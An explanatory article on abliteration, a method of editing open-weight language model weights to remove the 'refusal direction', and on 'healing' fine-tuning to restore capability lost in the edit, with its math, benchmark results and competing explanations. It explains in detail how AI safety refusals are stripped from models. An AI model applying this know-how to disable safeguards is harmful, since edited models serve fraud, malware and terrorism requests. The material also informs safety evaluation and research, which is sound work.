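# Fine-tuning to restore capabilities lost in abliterated language models

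## What are abliteration and healing?

Abliteration is a method of editing a language model so that it stops refusing requests. It directly calculates changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, without further training. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of the method's side effects, calls it the standard recipe behind popular "uncensored" models and notes that its promoters advertise it as surgical. However, edited models sometimes do worse than the originals on tests unrelated to refusal, such as those of knowledge or arithmetic. Some developers then train the edited model a little further to recover the lost ability, a step they call healing.

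### Refusal training and open weights

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of material, so that it follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones with a phrase such as "I cannot help with that". Most of a model's knowledge comes from the first stage, so a model that declines to explain something dangerous may still have the explanation in its weights.

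Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, whereas developers of closed models keep them on their own servers, where they can screen requests, update the model or withdraw it. Open-weight is a looser label than open source because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open-weight developers do not release the training code or data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that users can switch off any filter outside the model and alter the weights, and that developers cannot recall the copies. Access to the weights also lets independent researchers study models close to the frontier. Abliteration requires this access because it edits the weights.

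### The refusal direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers known as the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the vector's values at each layer activations.

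A vector with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a common hypothesis holds that models represent many concepts as directions in that space. How far an activation extends along a direction would then indicate how strongly the concept is present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction behind refusal. They ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

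d = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Averaging removes much of the variation among instructions within a group, such as topic or wording, and keeps the systematic differences between the groups. Dividing d by its length gives a vector r of length 1, the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate, so the researchers picked one per model. They wanted a direction that suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added. They also required that removing it barely change the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts, which they checked with KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

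The evidence that r controls refusal comes from two interventions, since a difference between averages shows only a correlation. Across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (another word for weights), removing r from every activation sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the unedited models had declined. Adding the unscaled vector d at a single layer increased refusals, even of harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

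It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple label. Their two sets of instructions differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, so the subtraction cannot separate the two. Researchers also disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews work that found several directions or a cone of them, as well as work in which distinct directions produced nearly the same refusals.

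### The edit

To remove a direction from an activation h, one measures how far h extends along r and subtracts exactly that much. The extent is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply matching entries and add the results. Three dimensions are enough to see it. Let h = (2, 1, 2) and r = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of h along r is

0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

and subtracting 2.2 times r, which is (0, 1.32, 1.76), leaves (2, −0.32, 0.24). The dot product of this new vector with r is zero. The first entry has not moved, because r has no extent there, while the other two have changed a good deal.

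Doing this at every layer for every token would work, but only while special code runs alongside the model. Abliteration builds the subtraction into the weights. Each layer contains matrices whose outputs go straight into the residual stream; in the field's jargon, they write to it. For each such matrix W the edit substitutes

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

where rᵀ is r laid on its side as a row. For an input t, the original matrix would add Wt to the stream. The edited one adds Wt minus its component along r, the same subtraction as in the example.

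Arditi and colleagues prove that the two procedures give identical results. If the residual stream has no component along r when it enters a layer, it has none when it leaves, because the layer's edited matrices only add vectors with no component along r. The stream also starts with no such component, because the edit covers the embedding matrix, which produces each token's initial vector. The edit must cover every matrix that writes to the stream, along with any constant terms, because any left unedited could add the direction back.

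Young notes that part of the removed direction still reaches the residual stream in models that normalise a block's output before adding it. This normalisation usually multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. If it doubled the third entry of (2, −0.32, 0.24), the result would again have a component of 0.192 along r.

The edit is tiny when measured by rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix's output can vary. The rank of W′ is at most one lower than that of W. In Llama 3 8B, that is one out of a possible 4,096, or about 0.02%. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that the model's other abilities would survive. Although the change has rank one, it alters almost every entry of each matrix, in all the layers at once, because r normally has a nonzero component along every axis.

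The name came from the developer FailSpy, who published early edited models under the label "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The edit does not always end refusal, and FailSpy warns in the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card* that the model may still refuse or lecture. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on a standard set of 159 harmful requests, using each model's default system prompt. They got harmful answers from Qwen 14B 84.3% of the time, but from Llama 2 70B only 4.4%.

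Some later methods remove several directions or restore the original scale of the weights after the edit. Others don't use a direction, and instead search for a weight change that makes the model's internal response to harmful prompts resemble its response to harmless ones. Young tested such methods on five pairs of older and newer models. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it, so newer models are not uniformly harder to edit.

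### Healing

Healing is further training of an edited model, meant to restore abilities that the edit reduced. Its success is measured against the source model, the model before abliteration, because scoring higher than the edited model doesn't show how much of the loss was recovered or whether the healed model also learned something the source model never had.

The term "healing" predates its use for abliteration. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (March 2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues studied the effect of deleting whole layers from a language model. After a deletion, the layer that follows the gap receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. The researchers proposed to "heal" this mismatch with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text. They could delete up to roughly half the layers of Llama 2 70B before its scores on question-answering tests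 collapsed. Healing raised those scores only modestly, but it restored the model's next-token prediction to near its original level.

Gromov and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning repaired the model or taught it something new. They compared a careful method of choosing which layers to delete with a crude one that drops the deepest layers except the last. The crude method did much worse before healing but almost as well afterward. The researchers took this as strong evidence that healing repairs the damage from deleting layers and does not add knowledge. The inference is sensible but indirect, since a model could also gain a little knowledge during the repair.

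Three months later Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, applied the word "healing" to an abliterated model whose scores had dropped on every benchmark tried, and used training on preferred and rejected answers to produce an early healed model, NeuralDaredevil-8B. Healing an abliterated model is meant to restore everything except refusal, which was removed on purpose, whereas healing a pruned model is meant to recover all that the deletion took away.

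Three benchmarks, standard sets of questions with agreed answers, recur in the evidence on both the damage and the repair:

- MMLU tests knowledge and problem solving across academic and professional subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions, so that random guessing scores 25%.
- GSM8K tests multi-step arithmetic with word problems of the kind set in grade school.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, on topics that include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

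A lower score on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret than a lower score on the other two benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues observe that its topics are close to those that trigger refusal, so a drop may reflect the intended change in behaviour more than a loss of ability.

### Who uses edited models, and who objects

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covered every method of removing refusal and counted originals separately from copies. It found 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions for use on ordinary computers.

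10a Labs also examined 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that rely on such models. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the programs and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. They also exclude private use.

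People want fewer refusals for various reasons. Labonne grants that refusal is "crucial for preventing misuse" but objects that it makes a model less flexible. Security professionals need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and a startup called Abliteration.ai uses that argument to sell access to edited models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that its co-founder wants defenders to "move as fast as possible", and also includes critics' warnings about misuse.

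Safety evaluators also remove refusal, but they do it to measure what a model can do. When a model declines a dangerous question, they cannot tell whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore test models before and after removing their safeguards. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on related technical questions, and call the rise in this product the safety gap. The gap widened with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. *Willing but Unable* (2026) uses abliteration to test whether models that write code are unwilling or unable to produce insecure programs. OpenAI disabled refusals by fine-tuning before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss, to see what an adversary could obtain (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, 2025).

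In this kind of test, if removing refusal also weakens the model, the evaluator will underestimate what a more careful attacker could get from it. Healing could correct the estimate, as long as the extra training does not make the model more capable than the source model.

The objection to the practice is that the same models serve people with harmful aims. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports a trial in which 27 models received requests for help with terrorism and fully refused 57% of the time. Two models that had lost their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The commentary still supports open models, but asks developers to test before release how well refusal withstands attempts to remove it. 10a Labs found that other accounts repackage each original 2.4 times on average, so withdrawing a model after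 release achieves little.

Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing model weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal from open-weight models and their simpler technique made this only marginally easier. That was a fair reading in 2024, when the edit still took some expertise, but automated tools have since removed much of that requirement. By 10a Labs' count, developers published about 89 original uncensored models per month before one such tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards.

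## How much capability does abliteration cost?

In most published measurements, abliteration lowers scores by about one percentage point or less on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and by a few points on TruthfulQA. Some edits do far more damage. One lowered a model's GSM8K score by nearly 19 points, although two other tools left the same model's score almost unchanged. If a loss is smaller than the benchmark's measurement error, researchers can't tell whether fine-tuning has repaired it.

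### Sampling error on benchmarks

A benchmark holds only a sample of the questions that could test a skill, and another sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) estimates how large such differences typically are. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. For a model that scores 72%, the formula gives

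√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,319) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 69.6% to 74.4%. Larger tests are more precise. MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, while a test of 100 questions can have one as large as 5.

The measured capability loss from abliteration is the difference between two benchmark scores, and both have sampling error. If those errors were independent, the difference on GSM8K would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a drop would have to exceed about 3.4 points to be significant at the 95% level. This test is too strict, because the source model and the edited model answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose an edit turns 60 right answers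 into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is 20 of the 1,319 questions, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of about √100 / 1,319, or 0.8 points. That loss is just large enough to detect with the paired test, but well below the 3.4 points that the unpaired test requires. When a study reports only the overall scores, readers have to use the stricter test.

### The first measurements

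Arditi and colleagues ran their benchmarks on all 13 chat models before and after the edit. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, they used ARC (grade-school science questions) and two tests of common sense, WinoGrande and a short version of HellaSwag. The table gives the changes on four of the six benchmarks in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average change | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
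| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) | +0.2 (Qwen 14B) |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) | +0.7 (Yi 34B) |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) | +1.5 (Llama 2 70B) |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) | −1.0 (Llama 2 70B) |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers name two main exceptions: Qwen 7B, with significant losses on MMLU and GSM8K, and Yi 34B, with losses on MMLU and WinoGrande. Qwen 7B's GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, a drop of more than three standard errors even by the stricter test. This drop also accounts for much of the average loss on GSM8K, since the other 12 models lost an average of only 0.3 points.

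On TruthfulQA, by contrast, all 13 models scored lower after abliteration. The test has 817 questions, so only the largest of these drops would be distinguishable from chance on its own. But if the edit had no effect and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that all 13 would fall is 1 in 8,192. The true probability is higher because the models answered the same questions and several belong to the same family, but chance is still a poor explanation.

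Later accounts quote different ranges for this loss. The paper's main text lists only the largest model in each family, with losses of 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its appendix covers all 13 models, and the largest loss there is 5.9 points, for Yi 6B. One later account mistakenly gives the maximum as 5.4, which is the figure for Gemma 2B. Smaller models lost more in all five families. In the Qwen family, the loss fell from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 3.7, 2.5 and then 1.4 points at 72 billion, so the 72B figure underestimates the loss to expect in a small model.

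When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise and pointed out that no conclusive evidence supports it. The edited model called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons why a government might keep such a secret. The second answer is less truthful, which can lower the model's score, but it does not show that the model has lost the relevant knowledge.

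Arditi and colleagues ran these tests without the special formatting that chat models normally receive. This is adequate for comparing a model before and after abliteration, but people don't use the models this way.

Removing any direction from a model might do some harm, so *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares removing the refusal direction with removing a random one in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each version answered 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the refusal direction changed scores by −2.1 to +0.7 points, and removing a random direction changed them by −0.6 to +0.5. The only sizable drop was in Qwen3-32B, which fell from 74.7% to 72.6% without the refusal direction but scored 74.8% without the random one. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so even that drop could be chance.

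### Losses that depend on the tool

The results so far come from researchers who chose their directions with care. Most people who edit models use a ready-made tool, and tools differ in which layers they edit and how strongly. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, an earlier study by the researcher behind *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared three of them on three models for which unedited scores were available. Heretic searches automatically for settings that lower both the number of refusals and the KL divergence from the source model. DECCP and ErisForge calculate the edit in a single pass. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent:

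| Model | Source | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |

Heretic's edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.81 points, which is more than a quarter of the original score and about ten times the standard error of the difference. The same edit lowered its MMLU score by 1.56 points and its HellaSwag score by 1.54. Those losses are probably real too, since both tests are large. DeepSeek-7B's loss of 4.47 points on GSM8K under Heretic is significant at the 95% level but not at the 99% level. The other GSM8K changes are within sampling error, including Yi-1.5-9B's gain of 1.51 points under DECCP, which Young describes as an improvement.

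Averages hide this pattern. Heretic's average loss on GSM8K was 7.81 points, which is not close to the loss for any of the three models. Without Yi-1.5-9B, the average would have been 2.3 points.

Young did not match the tools on how much refusal they removed. A gentler edit usually does less damage, so DECCP and ErisForge may have preserved more capability partly because they changed the models less. Young also made only one edit with each tool on each model. Heretic's search involves chance, so a second run on Yi-1.5-9B might have found a less harmful edit. The 18.81-point loss is therefore good evidence that abliteration can do serious damage, but it is hard to judge from it how often this happens. The model alone can't explain the loss, because two other edits of the same model left its arithmetic intact.

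### KL divergence as a check on damage

Running several benchmarks on every candidate edit takes time, so developers commonly use KL divergence as a quick check. Let P(i) be the probability that the source model gives to token i, and Q(i) the probability that the edited model gives to it. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and log is the natural logarithm. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the source model begins an answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "Here" 10% of the time, and the edit changes these figures to 70% and 30%. The divergence is

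0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116

Arditi and colleagues set their limit at an average of 0.1 on harmless prompts, so the edit in this example would have narrowly failed. Young (2025) likewise treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift. Both measurements cover only the first token of the answer, which makes them fast but leaves out everything the model writes afterwards.

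Early results gave reasons to doubt divergence as a check on capability loss. Arditi and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.069 for Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, and a higher divergence of 0.092 for Llama 2 13B, which lost only 0.3. In Young's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek-7B edited with Heretic had the lowest divergence of the eight models measured, 0.043, but lost 4.47 points, while Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost 0.15 points.

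*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* provides a larger test. Young scored 42 edited models, made from ten source models, on five benchmarks: GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU, a test of following explicit instructions, and two tests of writing short programs. Every edit had met the 0.1 limit when the search selected it. Each model's average change over the five benchmarks fell between a loss of 4.2 points and a gain of 0.9. Scores on single benchmarks changed more. For example, one edit of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on one programming test. The standard error of a single score was between 0.7 and 3.9 points, so Young treats differences of one or two points as noise.

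First-token divergence had effectively no correlation with change in capability (−0.03) across 56 edited models, which included the 42 plus repeat runs and a corrected version of one method. The corrected version caused the two largest losses. Young designed it for models that normalise a block's output, where the standard edit is incomplete. OLMo-2-32B lost an average of 8.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B lost an average of 21.4, including 53 points on one programming test. Both edits had passed the check, with divergences of 0.085 and 0.061.

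The search accepted only edits with a first-token divergence of 0.1 or less, so the correlation describes differences within a small range. A divergence of 1 or 2 could still be a useful warning, but Young's data show that a low first-token divergence does not guarantee that an edit is harmless.

A measure that covers whole answers predicted the change in capability better. Young took the source model's own answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how probable each token was under the source model and under the edited one. The average difference in log probability per token correlated at −0.48 with the change in capability (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24). Edits that moved the model further from its original answers therefore tended to reduce capability more, although much of the variation remains unexplained.

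Small differences per token add up over a long answer. Arditi and colleagues calculated essentially the same quantity in 2024, and for Llama 3 8B it was 0.018. Over 200 tokens that comes to 3.6, so the edited model is about 37 times less likely to produce the original answer word for word. Most of the alternatives may be just as good, since a correct solution can take many forms. But in a calculation with several steps, one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. The measure rose in all 13 of their models, most of all in Yi 34B, one of the two with significant losses outside TruthfulQA.

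Young's study also shows that refusal can be removed thoroughly with little loss of capability. It tested eight edited models published by others. Four of them refused less often than Young's best edit of the same source model, and their average capability changed by no more than 1 point.

### Is the loss on TruthfulQA avoidable?

If careless editing causes most of the damage, a better edit would make healing largely unnecessary. An independent tester compared two abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The first came from HuiHui AI, a prolific publisher of abliterated models, which described its own method as crude. That method takes the refusal direction from a single layer, chosen by rule of thumb, and does not check what else removing it affects. The tester made the second version with the screening procedure of Arditi and colleagues, then scored both versions and the source model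 on TruthfulQA under identical conditions.

TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the one best answer. MC2 is the share of the probability on the listed answers that the model gives to the true ones, averaged over all questions. The last column shows how many requests the model refused out of 39 that models normally decline.

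| Version | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.27 | 58.36 | 35 |
| Crude edit | 34.52 | 51.34 | 7 |
| Carefully selected edit | 35.25 | 52.20 | 0 |

The tester had predicted that about 75% of the loss came from the crude implementation. On MC2, careful selection reduced the 7.02-point loss by only 0.86 points, about 12%. The tester concluded that the other 88% was intrinsic to abliteration.

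The data support part of this conclusion. Two separately chosen directions produced losses of similar size, so the loss is unlikely to come from one bad choice of direction. The original bet also relied on a misleading figure, the 1.4 points that Qwen 72B lost in 2024. Yi 34B, which is closer in size to Qwen3.5-27B, lost 3.5 points in the same study. Even so, the careful edit lost 6.16 points, slightly more than any loss that Arditi and colleagues found.

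The 88% figure is much less reliable. The two edits' MC1 scores differ by six questions out of 817, and the sampling error is several times larger than that difference. The true advantage of careful selection could be zero or a few points, and a few points would be a substantial share of the loss.

The careful edit also removed more refusal, leaving no refusals among the 39 requests, while the crude edit left seven. The tester took this as further evidence that the capability loss is intrinsic, because removing refusal more cleanly had not avoided it. But the careful edit also caused a slightly smaller loss, and its advantage might have been greater if it had stopped at seven refusals. A fair comparison would hold the amount of refusal constant, which would be hard to do precisely with only 39 requests.

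"Intrinsic" is too broad a word in any case. The comparison shows only that selecting a single direction more carefully did not save much of this model's TruthfulQA score. Both edits subtract one direction, computed as a difference between averages, so another kind of edit might do better. The comparison also covers only TruthfulQA, and the results for Yi-1.5-9B suggest that a careful edit may avoid a loss in arithmetic even if it cannot avoid one on TruthfulQA.

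### Answer quality after editing and after fine-tuning

Multiple-choice tests do not require a model to write anything, so they can miss damage to its written answers. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the answers. They compared abliteration with direct fine-tuning, the older way of removing refusal, in Llama 3 models of several sizes.

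Abliterated models gave answers of nearly the same quality as the originals. After direct fine-tuning, ratings were typically 10 to 30 points lower, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology did not clearly show this decline, which is a reason to test written answers as well. The trivia test had only 100 questions, so it could easily miss a loss of two or three points, which other studies report for many edits. Young argues that the large losses in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* qualify the finding that abliteration preserves quality.

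Arditi and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama 3 8B using a different measure. They calculated each version's loss when predicting the original model's own answers, where a higher loss means worse predictions. The loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after abliteration and to 0.273 after fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers. On a separate set of ordinary instructions, fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.912 to 1.626. They suspect that the training answers resembled the answers in that set, in which case the improvement reflects a change of style rather than greater ability.

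When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe answers alone, the quality of the models' trivia answers still fell, so harmful training data was not the only cause of the lower ratings. Because healing is also fine-tuning, it can lower the quality of a model's answers even when the training data is harmless.

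## Why does removing one direction harm unrelated abilities?

Researchers and developers have proposed three causes for the damage. The refusal direction may carry information that the model uses for other tasks, the edit may erase a non-zero average that ordinary activations have along that direction, or the edit may change the scale of the weights. Experiments best support the second explanation, because correcting for the erased average stops some models from producing nonsense. There is much less evidence that any of the three lowers scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

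### Information shared with other tasks

The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so it picks up everything that differs systematically between the harmful and the harmless prompts. If the harmful set happens to contain more programming questions, some of the model's representation of programming will end up in the direction. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, writes the direction as a sum

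r = s + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

where s is the refusal signal, each a is the direction of some other concept, and each α gives the amount of that concept in the mixture. Removing r then removes part of each a as well. If this is what causes the damage, it should fall on tasks whose directions overlap with r, and subtracting the overlap before the edit should prevent it.

Cristofano estimated directions for concepts such as logic and coding from small sets of contrasting prompts, then compared them with the refusal direction using cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small image-and-text model from Alibaba, the refusal direction had a cosine of about −0.22 with logic and 0.18 with coding. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive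 or negative. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would typically produce, but modest. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.22 takes away 0.22², or about 5%, of the signal along the logic direction.

Cristofano then subtracted the overlapping concepts and compared an edit based on the cleaned direction with the standard edit in five models. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, Qwen3-VL-2B's perplexity rose from 7.27 to 8.83 after the standard edit but only to 7.29 after the cleaned one, and neither edited model refused any of the harmful test prompts. In the larger Qwen3-VL-4B, the first-token KL divergence was 2.088 after the standard edit and 0.044 after the cleaned one. Cleaning the direction did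 not improve perplexity in Ministral-3B, where it rose by 0.05 after the standard edit and 0.06 after the cleaned one.

These results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it. Cristofano found that perplexity on mathematics and programming problems was lower after the cleaned edit than in the source models in eight of ten comparisons. But the paper gives no such figures for the standard edit, which may not have damaged those abilities at all. Other features of the cleaned edit, such as adjusting its strength for each layer, could also have made it less harmful. And in Qwen3-VL-2B, the named concepts explained only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal direction, so subtracting them cannot have turned it very far. A small turn could still matter a great deal if ordinary activations have a large component along the part removed.

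Removing a random direction is a natural control, but a random direction barely overlaps with any task or with the average activation. The small changes in MMLU that *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* reports for this control are therefore compatible with several explanations. The consistent drop on TruthfulQA fits the idea of shared information, but it may just reflect the intended change in behaviour.

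### A non-zero average

Suppose that the component of the activations along r averages 2 on harmless prompts and 5 on harmful ones. Abliteration sets this component to 0 on every prompt. During training, later layers received values around 2 on harmless prompts, so even a question about arithmetic now gives them a value that they rarely or never received before.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no special meaning on this scale. A linear function is always zero when its input is zero, whereas an affine function can add a constant. In the example, an affine measure of refusal for an activation with extent x would be

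α = (x − 2) / 3

which is 0 for the average harmless prompt and 1 for the average harmful one. Setting x to 0 gives α = −2/3, which is further from refusal than an ordinary harmless prompt. The affine correction sets x to 2 instead. It removes the component of the activation h along r and then adds the harmless average back:

h′ = h − (h · r)r + 2r

If erasing the average causes the damage, plain removal should do the most damage in models whose average on harmless prompts is far from zero, and correcting for the average should prevent the damage.

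Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models. The clearest case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens as a transformer does. Simply removing the direction made it produce a jumble of digits and word fragments. When the researchers added back the harmless average, it wrote coherent sentences. This shows that a wrong constant can make a model incoherent, but the researchers scored refusal and not knowledge or arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the same problem accounts for a loss of one or two points in a transformer.

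Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found a similar collapse in a transformer and worked out its cause. They removed the direction only from the residual stream after the last layer, where the effect has an exact formula. This final vector h gives each token a score, and the token with the highest score comes next. Apart from an overall scaling that does not change the ranking, removing r changes the scores to

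old scores − √n × cos(h, r) × f

where n is the number of entries in h, and f is a fixed list that gives the effect of r on each token's score. The edit therefore always pushes on the same tokens, and only the cosine varies. If the cosine is close to zero on ordinary text, the edit leaves that text alone. If its average is far from zero, the edit favours the same few tokens at every step of every answer.

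In Google's Gemma-2-9B, this push was 1.03 times the natural spread of the scores, and half of the model's answers degenerated into repetition such as "Here Here Here". The ratio was 0.90 or less for every other combination of model and direction, and on average 0.6% of their answers degenerated. Dang and Ngo then subtracted from r its overlap with the average harmless activation. This brought the average cosine on harmless prompts to zero, and degenerate answers from Gemma-2-9B fell from 50% to 1%.

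They also counted how many ordinary answers each edit substantially rewrote. In the four models with a large overlap between r and the harmless average, adjusting the direction preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more of the ordinary answers. In the four with a small overlap, the difference was at most 5 points. The rank correlation between the overlap and the number of answers preserved was 0.98. Eight models is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers removed directions for four emotions, so it is not limited to refusal.

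The erased average can also explain why an edit sometimes fails to stop refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine with r was −0.28 on harmless prompts and 0.32 on harmful ones. Removing r sets the cosine to zero, which moves a harmful prompt only about half as far toward the harmless average as it should. The model still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal after the plain edit, compared with 19% after the adjusted edit.

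Adding the average back, as Marshall and colleagues do, also prevented the collapse. But in the three models with the largest overlap, it rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more of the ordinary answers than adjusting the direction did, and in Llama-3.2-3B it did worse than the plain edit. This is because adding a constant gives every activation the same component along r, which erases any variation around the average. The adjusted direction is perpendicular to the harmless average, so removing it preserves variation along that average. The models apparently used this variation, so the edit can remove information as well as a constant. A language model that compared the answers judged most of the rewritten ones no worse than the originals. The clear exception was Gemma-2-9B with the average added back, where it rated 28% of the answers worse and 4.5% better.

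None of this showed up on benchmarks. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.7 points in any model, even though one edit rewrote 88% of the ordinary answers, and GSM8K scores stayed within sampling error. A model's wording can change a lot while it still picks the same letter on a four-option question. The edits also came after the last layer, too late to disturb the calculations that produce a multiple-choice answer, whereas abliteration changes weights throughout the model. The experiment therefore explains collapse and altered wording well, but it could not have reproduced damage to the earlier layers.

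### Changes in weight norms

Each row of a weight matrix produces one entry of the output, and the row's norm, or length, sets how strongly that entry responds to the input. The edit subtracts the vector rᵀW from every row, scaled by r's entry for that row, so rows where r has a large entry change the most. Young suggested in 2025 that the altered norms might degrade a model because later layers were trained on outputs of a particular scale. If so, restoring each row's norm after the edit should recover some of the lost ability.

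A rough calculation suggests that the effect is usually small. A vector of length 1 with 4,096 entries has a typical entry of 1/64, or about 0.016. If the rows have similar norms and point in unrelated directions, the edit moves a typical row by about 1.6% of its length. Most of that movement is perpendicular to the row, so the norm changes by only a few hundredths of a percent. Larger changes require a direction concentrated in a few entries, which is plausible in Google's Gemma 3 models, where some activation entries are far larger than the rest.

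The main test of this cause is a blog post about one of those models, Gemma 3 12B. *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (Lai, 2025) compares the source model with a plain edit and with an edit that restored the norms. On NatInt, a community leaderboard's score that Lai treats as a measure of reasoning, the source model scored 18.72, the plain edit 18.64 and the norm-preserving edit 21.33. The plain edit lost only 0.08 points, so there was almost no damage to prevent, and the norm-preserving edit's gain over the source model needs a different explanation. Lai presents the result as an advantage of preserving norms and suggests that safety training had been holding back the model's reasoning. The gain could also be due to chance, since the post gives one score per version and no estimate of error.

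Restoring the norms can also partly undo the edit. If it rescales each row by a different factor, the output can regain a component along r, as it can when a model normalises a block's output after the edit.

Lai's edit included a second refinement, which Lai had described in an earlier post, *Projected Abliteration* (2025). It removes the component of the refusal direction that lies along the average harmless activation, much as Dang and Ngo later did at the last layer. This refinement concerns the erased average, not norms. In Gemma 3 12B, the refusal direction pointed partly away from the harmless average, and Lai argued that an edit should leave this component alone because the model already behaved correctly on harmless prompts.

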